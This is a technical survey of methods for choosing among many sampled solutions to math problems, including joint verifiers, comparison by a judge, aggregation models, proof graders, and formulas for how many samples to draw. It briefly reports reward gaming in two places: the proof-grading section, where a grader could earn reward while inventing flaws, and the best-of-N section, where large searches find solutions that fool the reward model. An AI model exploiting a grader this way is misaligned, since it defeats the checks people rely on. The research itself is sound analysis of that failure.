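A reward model usually scores each solution without seeing the others, and a fixed rule then combines the scores. But solutions to the same problem contain information about each other. In the Jeff and Brad problem, one solution gives Jeff 80 dollars and another gives him 400. Someone who reads both knows that at least one is wrong, and can check which shares add up to 100. Several methods therefore let a model read many solutions at once to score them, pick one, or write a new one.

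### Scoring the candidates together

The Multi-Sequence Verifier of Kim and colleagues is a single transformer layer, the basic building block of a language model. It takes as input the policy's hidden states at the tokens of all N final answers, along with the share of solutions that agree with each answer. One part of the layer lets every answer draw on information from every other answer, and another part connects only equivalent answers. The verifier outputs the probability that each candidate is right and is trained on the answer checker's labels.

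Training the verifier took about 50 minutes and used 64 solutions to each of only 224 problems. The verifier reads one policy's hidden states, so it has to learn from that policy's samples and starts out as an on-policy reward model. It can't be used with a model whose hidden states are unavailable.

The table shows accuracy when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generates 64 solutions per problem. The probe is a small network that scores each solution separately, using the hidden state at the end of its answer.

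| Selection method | MATH | AIME, 1983–2024 | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.2% | 35.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.9% | 46.9% | 33.9% |
| Probe | 74.3% | 49.0% | 33.4% |
| Same verifier, one solution at a time | 72.5% | 46.2% | 31.8% |
| Multi-Sequence Verifier | 76.1% | 51.0% | 35.4% |

The joint verifier, which sees the other candidates, scored 3.6 to 4.8 percentage points higher than the same design without them, but only about two points higher than the simpler probe. With four solutions per problem instead of 64, it did no better than the probe combined with a weighted vote.

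Much of the verifier's advantage may come from information about which answers agree. When Kim and colleagues replaced the program that recognises equivalent answers with coin flips and retrained the verifier, it scored 33.6% on Omni-MATH, about the same as the probe. It had learned to ignore the random information, which a weighted vote can't do.

### Picking one solution after comparing them

In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model the problem and up to 16 numbered summaries of solutions. They prompted the model to group the solutions by answer, look for contradictions, and finish with the number of the best one. The model had no special training for this. To choose among 64 solutions, it picked a winner from each of four groups of 16 and then compared the four winners.

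Toshniwal and colleagues tested this on 256 problems from AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with QwQ-32B both writing and judging the solutions. The majority vote scored 68.4%. QwQ scored 69.1% when it judged each solution separately and 72.1% when it compared them. Repeating the comparison eight times and taking a vote raised this to 73.4%, still far below the coverage of 85.2%. A 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model from Qwen scored only 66.8%, which they attribute to its training on a different data distribution.

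Comparing two solutions at a time worked as well as comparing 16, so the benefit seems to come from comparing solutions at all, not from seeing many at once. Larger groups mainly save work, since choosing among 64 solutions takes 63 pairwise comparisons but only five in groups of up to 16.

These comparisons involve long reasoning, which uses compute that could go to drawing more samples. With QwQ, 16 solutions and 16 comparisons scored 71.9%, while a vote over 32 solutions scored 68.0%. With the stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528, comparison was slightly worse than extra samples at the smallest budget (82.4% against 82.8%) and better at the largest (87.1% against 84.4%).

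The judge has to be capable. Kim and colleagues tried GenSelect with their 1.5-billion-parameter policy judging its own solutions. With 16 candidates, GenSelect scored 35.6% on AIME, no better than a majority vote, while the joint verifier scored 46.2%. GenSelect also took about 130 seconds per group, compared with 0.006 seconds for the joint verifier.

Training can make a small model better at choosing among candidates. For *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), the team had QwQ-32B make a million selections from groups containing both right and wrong solutions, then kept the 565,000 correct selections as training data. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) instead used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B. At most half of the candidates in each training group were correct, so that picking a common answer wouldn't be enough. The trained model consistently beat both the untrained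 model and majority voting.

The order of the candidates can also influence a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. Every candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, which cancels a preference for either position on average. They then compare the leaders of this round with all the other candidates. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. The selection results are for coding, robotics and medical tasks, so it is unknown how much the method would help in mathematics.

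### Writing a new solution from the candidates

The accuracy of a model that picks a candidate can't exceed coverage. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) instead further trained a copy of Qwen3-1.7B, called AggLM, to write a new solution. AggLM reads the problem and eight solutions, with a warning that any, all or none of them may be correct. In training, it receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

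The table gives averages over four contests, AIME and HMMT in 2024 and 2025, with 30 problems each. AceMath-72B is an outcome reward model.

| Method | Solutions by Qwen3-1.7B | Solutions by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 33.0% | 57.8% |
| Best-of-8 with AceMath-72B | 37.1% | 58.6% |
| Untrained Qwen3-1.7B as aggregator | 41.5% | 65.7% |
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 65.3% |
| AggLM | 46.5% | 68.9% |
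| Coverage with 8 samples | 54.7% | 74.1% |

AggLM also helped with solutions by a larger model that wasn't used in its training. Its advantage over the vote was largest when the candidates disagreed most, and the two methods did about equally well when one answer was common.

The choice of training groups mattered a lot. When the majority answer was wrong in every group, rewards were rare and AggLM hardly improved on the untrained model (41.7% on average). When trained on all the available groups, most of which majority voting would already get right, it reached only 43.0%. The version in the table was trained on one easy group for every two hard ones.

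Zhao and colleagues give an example in which AggLM found the right answer, 510, although none of the candidates had it. They describe this as combining useful strategies from the candidates. But in its written reasoning, the model calculates 510 itself and then goes over why the other solutions gave 15, 28 and 508, so it may have solved the problem independently.

To test whether the extra training explained AggLM's score, Zhao and colleagues trained the original model to solve the same problems without candidates. It averaged 34.5%, compared with AggLM's 46.5%, so the candidates helped on average. Another result suggests that poor candidates can do harm. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote the candidates without its usual long reasoning, AggLM averaged 19.9%, while the original model scores 33.0% on the same contests when it reasons at length and sees no candidates. That long reasoning, however, takes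 about three times as many tokens as writing an aggregated solution.

### Do the candidates help, or the extra attempt?

In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) compared having Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 read four candidate solutions and then answer with having it solve the problem again from scratch, with the same settings and length limit. The same model generated the candidates, which were cut off at their first answer. The problems were the 30 from AIME 2025 and 30 from HMMT 2025.

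The study sorted 472 sets of candidates by how many candidates in each set were correct. The third column shows the results when the model saw the candidates' final answers but not their reasoning.

| Correct candidates | Aggregation | Answers only | Fresh solve | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 18.6% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 53.9% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 71.0% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

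When every candidate was wrong, the model still found the right answer 15.5% of the time. Reading the candidates lowered its accuracy by an average of 12 points compared with a control in which it saw none, so this result is not evidence that it combined useful steps from failed solutions.

When two or more candidates were correct, aggregation scored 29 points higher than a fresh solve but 7 points lower than the majority vote, which needs no further model call. The 7-point difference could easily be chance. The vote did better on 10 problems and aggregation on 4, and a split at least that uneven would occur 18% of the time if neither method were better.

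The vote's scores result largely from how the sets were sorted. A single correct candidate gets one vote, so it can win only if all four answers differ and the alphabetical tie-break favours it. Aggregation's 67.2% shows that it can often find a lone correct answer when counting votes can't. A good reward model might find it too, but the study didn't test one.

The number of problems is small, and the test ignores ties, counting only how many problems favour each method. For sets with no correct candidate, aggregation and a fresh solve differed on only about 20 of 55 problems, and the result was barely statistically significant (an adjusted p-value of 0.0236, with a threshold of 0.025). With one correct candidate, the 24-point advantage over a fresh solve was not significant. Farmanfarmaian followed a rule set in advance when adding the HMMT problems after an inconclusive result on AIME,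 but worked out the statistical correction for this afterwards.

The original responses were lost, so the study generated new ones and scored them by the first answer and by the last. Under both scoring methods, accuracy again fell when no candidate was correct and rose when at least two were. When at least two were correct, the advantage of showing the candidates' reasoning along with their answers shrank from 16 points to less than one if the last answer counted.

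It is less clear why wrong candidates do harm. On AIME, 85% of the aggregator's wrong answers matched a candidate's answer, compared with 37% of the wrong answers from a fresh solve, which did not see the candidates. Yet solutions to entirely different problems did at least as much harm. Accuracy was 12.7% with these unrelated solutions, 17.3% with relevant wrong candidates, and 29.1% for a fresh solve in the same run. When the aggregator was given unrelated solutions, more than half of its wrong answers were copied from them.

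The model may also have reasoned too little. Given four wrong candidates, it read about 18,700 tokens but wrote only 1,700, compared with 8,300 for a fresh solve under the same length limit. Aggregation was also about four times faster, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more accurate for the same amount of compute.

The model can combine partial results when they are easy to use. In an artificial task where the answer was the sum of two numbers, each found in a different wrong candidate, aggregation succeeded 76.7% of the time, while solving the problem from scratch never succeeded. The study doesn't show how often the model combines partial results from real solutions, and it tested only one small model, without training it for aggregation. A reasoning-trained version of the model got so many answers right that only three problems had sets with no correct candidate.

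One can count how many candidates agree without knowing how many are correct. It might therefore work well to accept an answer with clear support and use an aggregator only when the candidates are split, which is where AggLM gained most.

### Repeated rounds

In each round of *recursive self-aggregation* (Venkatraman and others, 2025), the model reads small groups of solutions from a pool and writes new ones that replace the whole pool. Farmanfarmaian cites results with the same Qwen model, a pool of 16, groups of four and ten rounds. The method scored 73.2% on AIME 2025 and 47.6% on HMMT 2025, compared with 68.3% and 35.0% for a majority vote with the same generation budget.

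These gains don't require the model to combine ideas from wrong solutions. Suppose 10% of the pool is correct and the aggregation rates in the table above apply. A random group of four has no correct solution 66% of the time, one 29% of the time and two or more 5% of the time. The next three pools would be about 34%, 67% and 86% correct. Even if groups with no correct solution always failed, the model would still raise the share to 24% in the first round just by finding and copying correct answers. The real rates vary between problems, and a convincing wrong answer could spread in the same way.

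### Selecting among proofs

A proof has no short final answer to check or count, so selection depends on a grader that judges the whole argument.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained such a grader on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. The grader writes an analysis of the proof and then gives a score. Its reward is

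1 − |predicted score − expert's score|,

provided it follows the required format. This alone leaves a loophole, because the grader can give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The team therefore had experts rate the analyses too, and trained a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Its rating then multiplied the first grader's reward. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores, but these ratings came from the meta-verifier and not from people.

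Shao and colleagues then used the grader as the reward model for training a policy to write proofs, and retrained the grader on new proofs to keep up with the policy. They labelled each new proof using many analyses of it, which the meta-verifier checked. In the last two rounds, this method replaced human labelling entirely. They report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no rate of agreement in the main text.

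For the hardest problems, the final model writes and grades the proofs. It starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In every round, it selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that report flaws. It then writes a corrected proof for each proof-analysis pair. It stops when a proof passes all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds.

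Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 of 120 points. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and on the others it had usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. The experts' review is the most convincing check of the grader, though it covers only 24 problems. The search favoured any proofs the grader overrates, and experts still found most of the selected proofs sound.

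Passing 64 checks is strong evidence that a proof is correct only if the grader has a fair chance of detecting each flaw. If it misses a flaw 90% of the time and the checks are independent, a proof with that flaw passes all 64 about once in 850 attempts. But one round of search produces 512 new proofs, and if all of them had such a flaw, the chance that at least one passed would be 45%. If the grader misses the flaw 99% of the time, a single flawed proof passes all 64 checks more than half the time. The checks are also unlikely to be fully independent, since the same model performs all of them and wrote the proof.

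## Deciding how many solutions to sample

Drawing another sample can't lower coverage, because any correct solution already sampled stays in the batch. But it can lower accuracy, because new samples also include wrong solutions, and the reward model or the vote sometimes selects a wrong answer. How many samples are worth drawing depends on how often that happens.

### When the reward model accepts or rejects

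In the simplest case, the reward model accepts or rejects each solution, and the system submits a random accepted one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. Let p be the solve rate (the probability that a sample is correct), τ the probability that the reward model accepts a correct solution, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The probability that a sample is both correct and accepted is

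a = τp,

and the probability that it is accepted at all is

s = τp + f(1 − p).

Picking a random accepted solution is equivalent to shuffling the samples and taking the first accepted one. That solution is correct with probability a/s, however many rejected ones came before it. The reward model accepts at least one of N samples with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Multiplying the two gives the probability of submitting a correct solution:

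S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. The formula assumes that samples for the same problem are independent, and it counts a problem as failed if the reward model rejects every sample.

The table shows the result for two problems when τ = 90% and f = 10%.

| Samples | Coverage, p = 20% | Success, p = 20% | Coverage, p = 2% | Success, p = 2% |
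|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% | 8% | 6% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 28% | 13% |
| 64 | 100% | 69% | 73% | 16% |

On the easier problem, success is close to its ceiling at 16 samples. On the harder one, coverage reaches 73% at 64 samples, but success levels off near 16% because accepted wrong solutions outnumber accepted correct ones by more than five to one. Doubling the samples again would add almost nothing, while halving f would raise the ceiling to 27%.

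False acceptances matter much less when N is small. They lower success by at most N · f compared with a reward model that has the same τ but never accepts a wrong solution. With f = 0.1% and 16 samples, the loss is at most 1.6 percentage points. With 1,000 samples, the bound is 100 percentage points, so it is uninformative.

The best acceptance threshold therefore depends on N. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers τ from 90% to 50% and f from 10% to 1%. On the problem with p = 20%, the two thresholds compare as follows.

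| Samples | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 10% |
| 4 | 48% | 34% |
| 16 | 69% | 78% |
| 64 | 69% | 93% |

The strict threshold often rejects the only correct solution when there are few samples, but a larger set usually contains another correct one, so avoiding wrong ones matters more. Iyengar found this pattern in real data on software repair, where a language model scored each proposed fix. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy was to use no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

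### Why the average solve rate misleads

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so predicting accuracy on a benchmark means averaging its results over the problems rather than applying it to the average solve rate. With the lenient threshold, if half the problems have p = 20% and half have p = 2%, the average ceiling is 42%. Applying the formula to the average solve rate of 11% would give 53%.

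Iyengar measures this effect on coverage using a public collection of 10,000 Llama-3-8B-Instruct samples for each of 128 MATH problems. On average, 27% of the samples are correct. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would cover 96% of the problems, but the measured solve rates imply only 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

With far more samples, coverage reaches 98%, but majority-vote accuracy stays near 43%. This is because extra samples don't help the vote when a wrong answer is the most common one. Part of the gap probably comes from lucky guesses, which inflate coverage.

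Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second policy. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B each solve the same 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, dividing the samples between them would add about 5 percentage points, but the actual gain is 1.6.

### Why best-of-N can get worse

In the accept-or-reject case, success on a problem never falls as N grows. With best-of-N it can fall, because best-of-N selects only the highest-scoring solution.

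Suppose a reward model gives a policy's solutions to one problem these invented scores.

| Score | Share of samples | Share of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 19% | 82% |
| Above 0.95 | 1% | 50% |

This is a good reward model apart from the top 1%, where it gives very high scores to a rare kind of wrong solution. To find the accuracy of best-of-N, number the score ranges from lowest to highest. Let R_b be the probability that a sample falls in range b or a lower one, with R_0 = 0, and let c_b be the share of solutions in range b that are correct. Then

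P_N = Σ_b (R_b^N − R_{b−1}^N) · c_b,

where the term in brackets is the probability that the highest of N scores falls in range b. The next table compares this with accepting every solution that scores at least 0.5 and picking one at random.

| Samples | Best-of-N | Random accepted solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16% |
| 4 | 49% | 47% |
| 16 | 75% | 78% |
| 64 | 67% | 80% |
| 256 | 52% | 80% |

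The accuracy of best-of-N peaks at about 20 samples and then falls towards 50%, the share of correct solutions in the top range. With 256 samples, the highest score comes from that range 92% of the time. If 95% of the solutions in the top range were correct, best-of-N would keep improving and beat the random choice. The accuracy it approaches as N grows depends only on the solutions with the highest scores, and an ordinary test contains few of those. Among 2,400 labelled samples with these proportions, only about 24 would score above 0.95.

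Selection also makes the chosen solutions less typical of the policy. If a solution scores higher than a fraction u of the policy's samples, best-of-N makes it N · u^(N−1) times as common among the chosen solutions as among ordinary samples. For the very highest scores, this factor is close to N. Averaging its logarithm over the chosen solutions gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Without ties, it equals

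log N − (N − 1)/N,

and ties can only make it smaller. With natural logarithms, this is 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.0 for N = 400. An on-policy reward model learns from the policy's ordinary samples, so a mistake that occurs once in 400 samples has little influence on its training. Best-of-400 can nevertheless select such a mistake regularly.

Cobbe and colleagues trained their reward model on the policy's own samples, but accuracy still declined beyond 400 samples. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds solutions that fool the reward model. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the same problem outside mathematics. They used a large reward model as the standard of quality and trained smaller ones on its judgements to select answers. As selection by a small model became stronger, quality as measured by the large model first rose and then fell.

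One remedy from 2021 is to take a majority vote among the highest-scoring solutions, so that a single overrated solution can't decide the answer by itself. With 100 samples, Cobbe and colleagues got the best results by counting only the top three to five solutions. With 3,200 samples, counting about the top 30 worked best.

Iyengar's results show that the right method depends on more than the number of samples. One method picks the solution with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many reward models and language-model judges. On MATH-500, its accuracy was 86% to 93% with 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% for using a judge to accept or reject solutions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy was only about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judgement per solution.

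More labels can also improve the reward model. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compare training on reward labels for a policy's own solutions with training to imitate correct solutions. Under certain assumptions about the policy, they prove that the advantage of using rewards grows with the square root of the number of tokens allowed per problem, provided the amount of training data grows with that token budget. This supports collecting more on-policy labels as budgets grow, but it doesn't imply that a fixed reward model can rank ever more samples.

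### When repeated scoring helps

Instead of drawing more samples, one can score each sample several times. This helps when a judge's verdicts vary at random but are right on average.

Suppose a judge gives a right solution an average score of 0.70 and a wrong one 0.60, and each score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.20. The right solution scores higher 64% of the time with one score each, and 92% of the time when 16 scores are averaged. If the judge overrates the wrong solution, so that it averages 0.70 and the right one 0.60, the right solution scores higher only 36% of the time with one score each, and 8% with 16. Averaging more scores reduces the noise, but it also makes a consistent error more likely to decide the result.

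Voting on yes-or-no verdicts has the same effect. If each verdict accepts a solution with probability 75%, a majority of nine independent verdicts accepts it 95% of the time. If the probability is 25%, the majority accepts it only 5% of the time. Let T_k and F_k be the probabilities that a majority of k verdicts accepts a right and a wrong solution. Iyengar shows that k verdicts lower the precision ceiling, compared with a single one, exactly when

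F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1,

so the vote must increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges and solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, picking a judge at random for each verdict. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one verdict to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The relative increase was larger for wrong answers, and the ceiling fell on 61% of the problems. Overall accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, depending on N.

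On GPQA, a majority vote of nine verdicts accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four samples and by 4.8 points with 64. The judges seem to have disagreed more often about wrong answers to these questions, so the majority could reject them.

Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks. Its share of correct comparisons rose from 74.7% with one scoring pass to 77.5% with 16. Later passes helped less, which they attribute to errors that the passes share. Whole-number scores were tied in 26.7% of comparisons. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them, eliminated these ties, and one pass with this method was as accurate as 16 passes with whole-number scores.

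Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, go further, calling repeated scoring by one judge redundant. They argue that averaging doesn't change a judge's expected score for right or wrong solutions, and cite a finding that five calls to a strong judge usually select no better than one. They acknowledge, however, that their measure doesn't fully determine selection accuracy. In the example above, averaging raised the success rate from 64% to 92% even though it left the expected scores unchanged. How much repetition helps depends on how noisy the judge is, and it doesn't help when the judge gives nearly the same score every time.

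Their own method combines different judges and needs no labelled answers. It starts from the fact that if judges' errors are independent, any agreement beyond chance comes from the correctness of the solutions. The covariance of two judges' verdicts is then the product of two numbers, one for each judge, that measure how much better than chance the judge is. For judges 1, 2 and 3,

u₁² = C₁₂ · C₁₃ / C₂₃,

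where C₁₂ is the covariance between judges 1 and 2. If the covariances are C₁₂ = 0.12, C₁₃ = 0.08 and C₂₃ = 0.06, then u₁ = 0.4, and similarly u₂ = 0.3 and u₃ = 0.2, so judge 1 deserves the most trust. Real judges do share errors, so FUSE first looks for cut-offs between "right" and "wrong" that make the covariances fit this pattern better. Like a majority vote, the method still depends on most of the judges being better than chance. If most judges make the same mistake, their agreement looks like evidence that they are reliable.

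Asking the judge different questions is another way to avoid repeating one error. When Kwok and colleagues had it consider only one criterion, such as whether the output had the required form, 75.2% to 76.4% of its comparisons were correct. Combining three criteria raised this to 78.3%.

### How much strong policies gain

Sampling adds fewer percentage points as the policy improves. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results on MATH-500. The fourth column gives the result of their best strategy for each policy, either best-of-N or one of two kinds of step-by-step search. The last two columns compare that result with the single answer.

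| Policy | Single answer | Majority vote | Best strategy | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 40.2 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% | 30.8 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% | 44.8 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 23.6 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 14.2 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 8.2 | 47% |
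| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 8.0 | 49% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that sampling and search help weak policies much more than strong ones. This is clearly true in percentage points, where the smallest policy gained five times as much as the largest Qwen model. Most of the difference arises because strong policies have fewer errors to remove, and the share of errors removed differed much less between the two models.

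The size of the PRM relative to the policy may explain part of the remaining difference. The 91.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy matches the paper's result with a 72-billion-parameter PRM. If the other policies used the same PRM, it was 144 times the size of the smallest policy but no bigger than the largest.

The results of Lee, Ma and colleagues also suggest that a stronger policy doesn't necessarily lose much of the benefit. With 100 samples per problem on MATH-500, FUSE raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 49.9% to 83.9% and that of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 78.0% to 92.8%. It removed about two thirds of the errors for each policy, although the two had somewhat different sets of judges.

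Harder problems give a strong policy more room to improve. Liu and colleagues raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, from 92.4% to 95.2% on MATH-500 and from 63.3% to 83.3% on the 2024 AIME, a gain of six problems out of 30. A larger budget didn't always help on hard problems. With 512 samples, the smallest Llama policy improved from 66.2% to 72.2% on MATH-500 but fell from five correct answers to three on AIME, a difference that could easily be chance.

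Lee, Ma and colleagues report two tests of stronger reasoning models, with 50 samples per question. In one, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 answered 123 modified problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, a pool of candidate problems for the contest. A single answer was right 53.3% of the time, the majority vote 57.7%, and the answer chosen by nine judges together 63.8%. Averaging the nine judges' scores worked as well as FUSE, probably because the judges were about equally good and their errors were nearly independent.

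The second test used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, since superseded, on 649 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a difficult collection that covers many subjects besides mathematics. FUSE raised accuracy only from 52.1% to 54.3%. The best single judge, GPT-5.2, reached 53.5%, and choosing by the average score of the seven judges gave 51.4%, slightly worse than picking a solution at random. Lee, Ma and colleagues had removed questions for which the policy produced no correct answer, so a perfect judge could have raised accuracy far more.

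The small gain suggests that the main problem with a frontier policy is finding a judge that can recognise its mistakes. A much stronger model can judge a small policy's answers, but no such model is available for the strongest policies. Kwok and colleagues got somewhat larger gains outside mathematics. With five attempts per command-line task, they raised GPT-5.5's score from 83.1% to 86.5%, while coverage was 92.1%. The judge can also read program output and error messages in these tasks, which may make failures easier to recognise than in a mathematical argument.

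### Planning from a labelled pilot

The solve rate and the reward model's error rates can be measured in a *pilot*, a small set of problems with known answers. The 2,400 labelled samples from the test described earlier would be enough for a first estimate. Under the accept-or-reject formula, drawing one more sample after the first N adds

a(1 − s)^N

to the probability of success. With τ = 90% and f = 10%, the fifth sample adds 5.4 percentage points on the problem with p = 20%, and the seventeenth adds only 0.15. On the problem with p = 2%, the fifth adds 1.1 points and the seventeenth 0.25. From the fourteenth sample on, the harder problem benefits more, although its first sample is worth only a tenth as much.

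Under this selection rule, the system can stop at the first accepted solution, since later samples don't make the accepted ones more likely to be right. On the easier problem, stopping early with a limit of 16 samples gives the same 69% success with an average of 3.8 samples. Best-of-N can't stop early, because a later sample may score higher. Iyengar tested early stopping in a simulation based on measured error rates for programming problems. Early stopping used 5% to 25% less of the budget for about the same success, and using the remainder on unsolved problems raised success by an average of 0.56 points. The gains were modest partly because the policies never solved most of these problems.

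Iyengar's full method, SPLIT, also chooses which policies to sample and how many verdicts to collect. It estimates the spread of solve rates and the judges' errors from a pilot, typically with 32 samples per problem. It then predicts how well each possible plan would do and picks the best. It only needs to rank the plans correctly, so its forecasts can be too high or too low as long as they are off by similar amounts for every plan. In one experiment, the worst forecasts were wrong by 3.2 to 8.5 points on average, depending on the budget, but the chosen plans were within 1.2 points of the best.

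The table shows by how many percentage points each rule fell short of the best possible plan on new questions when a verdict took as much compute as a sample.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Always one verdict per solution | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine verdicts per solution | 1.69 | 3.84 |

A pilot would hardly have been worth the effort on MATH-500, where one verdict per solution did practically as well, but it gained more than two points on GPQA. The paper's most dramatic comparison, on MATH, is less informative. SPLIT came within 0.54 points of the best plan, while always using the strongest model fell 12.35 points short. But that rule submitted nothing when the budget was too small for one sample from the 70-billion-parameter model, a mistake anyone would avoid without a pilot. The experiment also simulated the reward model, with fixed error rates,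 although the solutions were real.

Forecasts from a pilot can be wrong if they use one average error rate for all problems. On GPQA, the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. When Iyengar ignored this variation, the predicted gain from nine verdicts with 64 samples was 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. Using the error rates measured on each pilot question gave a prediction of 4.6. Forecasts for best-of-N are less reliable because they depend on the few highest scores. On software repair, extending the curve from the pilot predicted best-of-N results better than SPLIT did.

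The pilot also has to use the current policy. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored solutions by two Llama policies, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 reward models accepted the larger policy's wrong answers more often than the smaller policy's. When the threshold was reset for each policy so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 still accepted more of the larger policy's wrong answers. A new threshold may therefore be enough when the policy changes.
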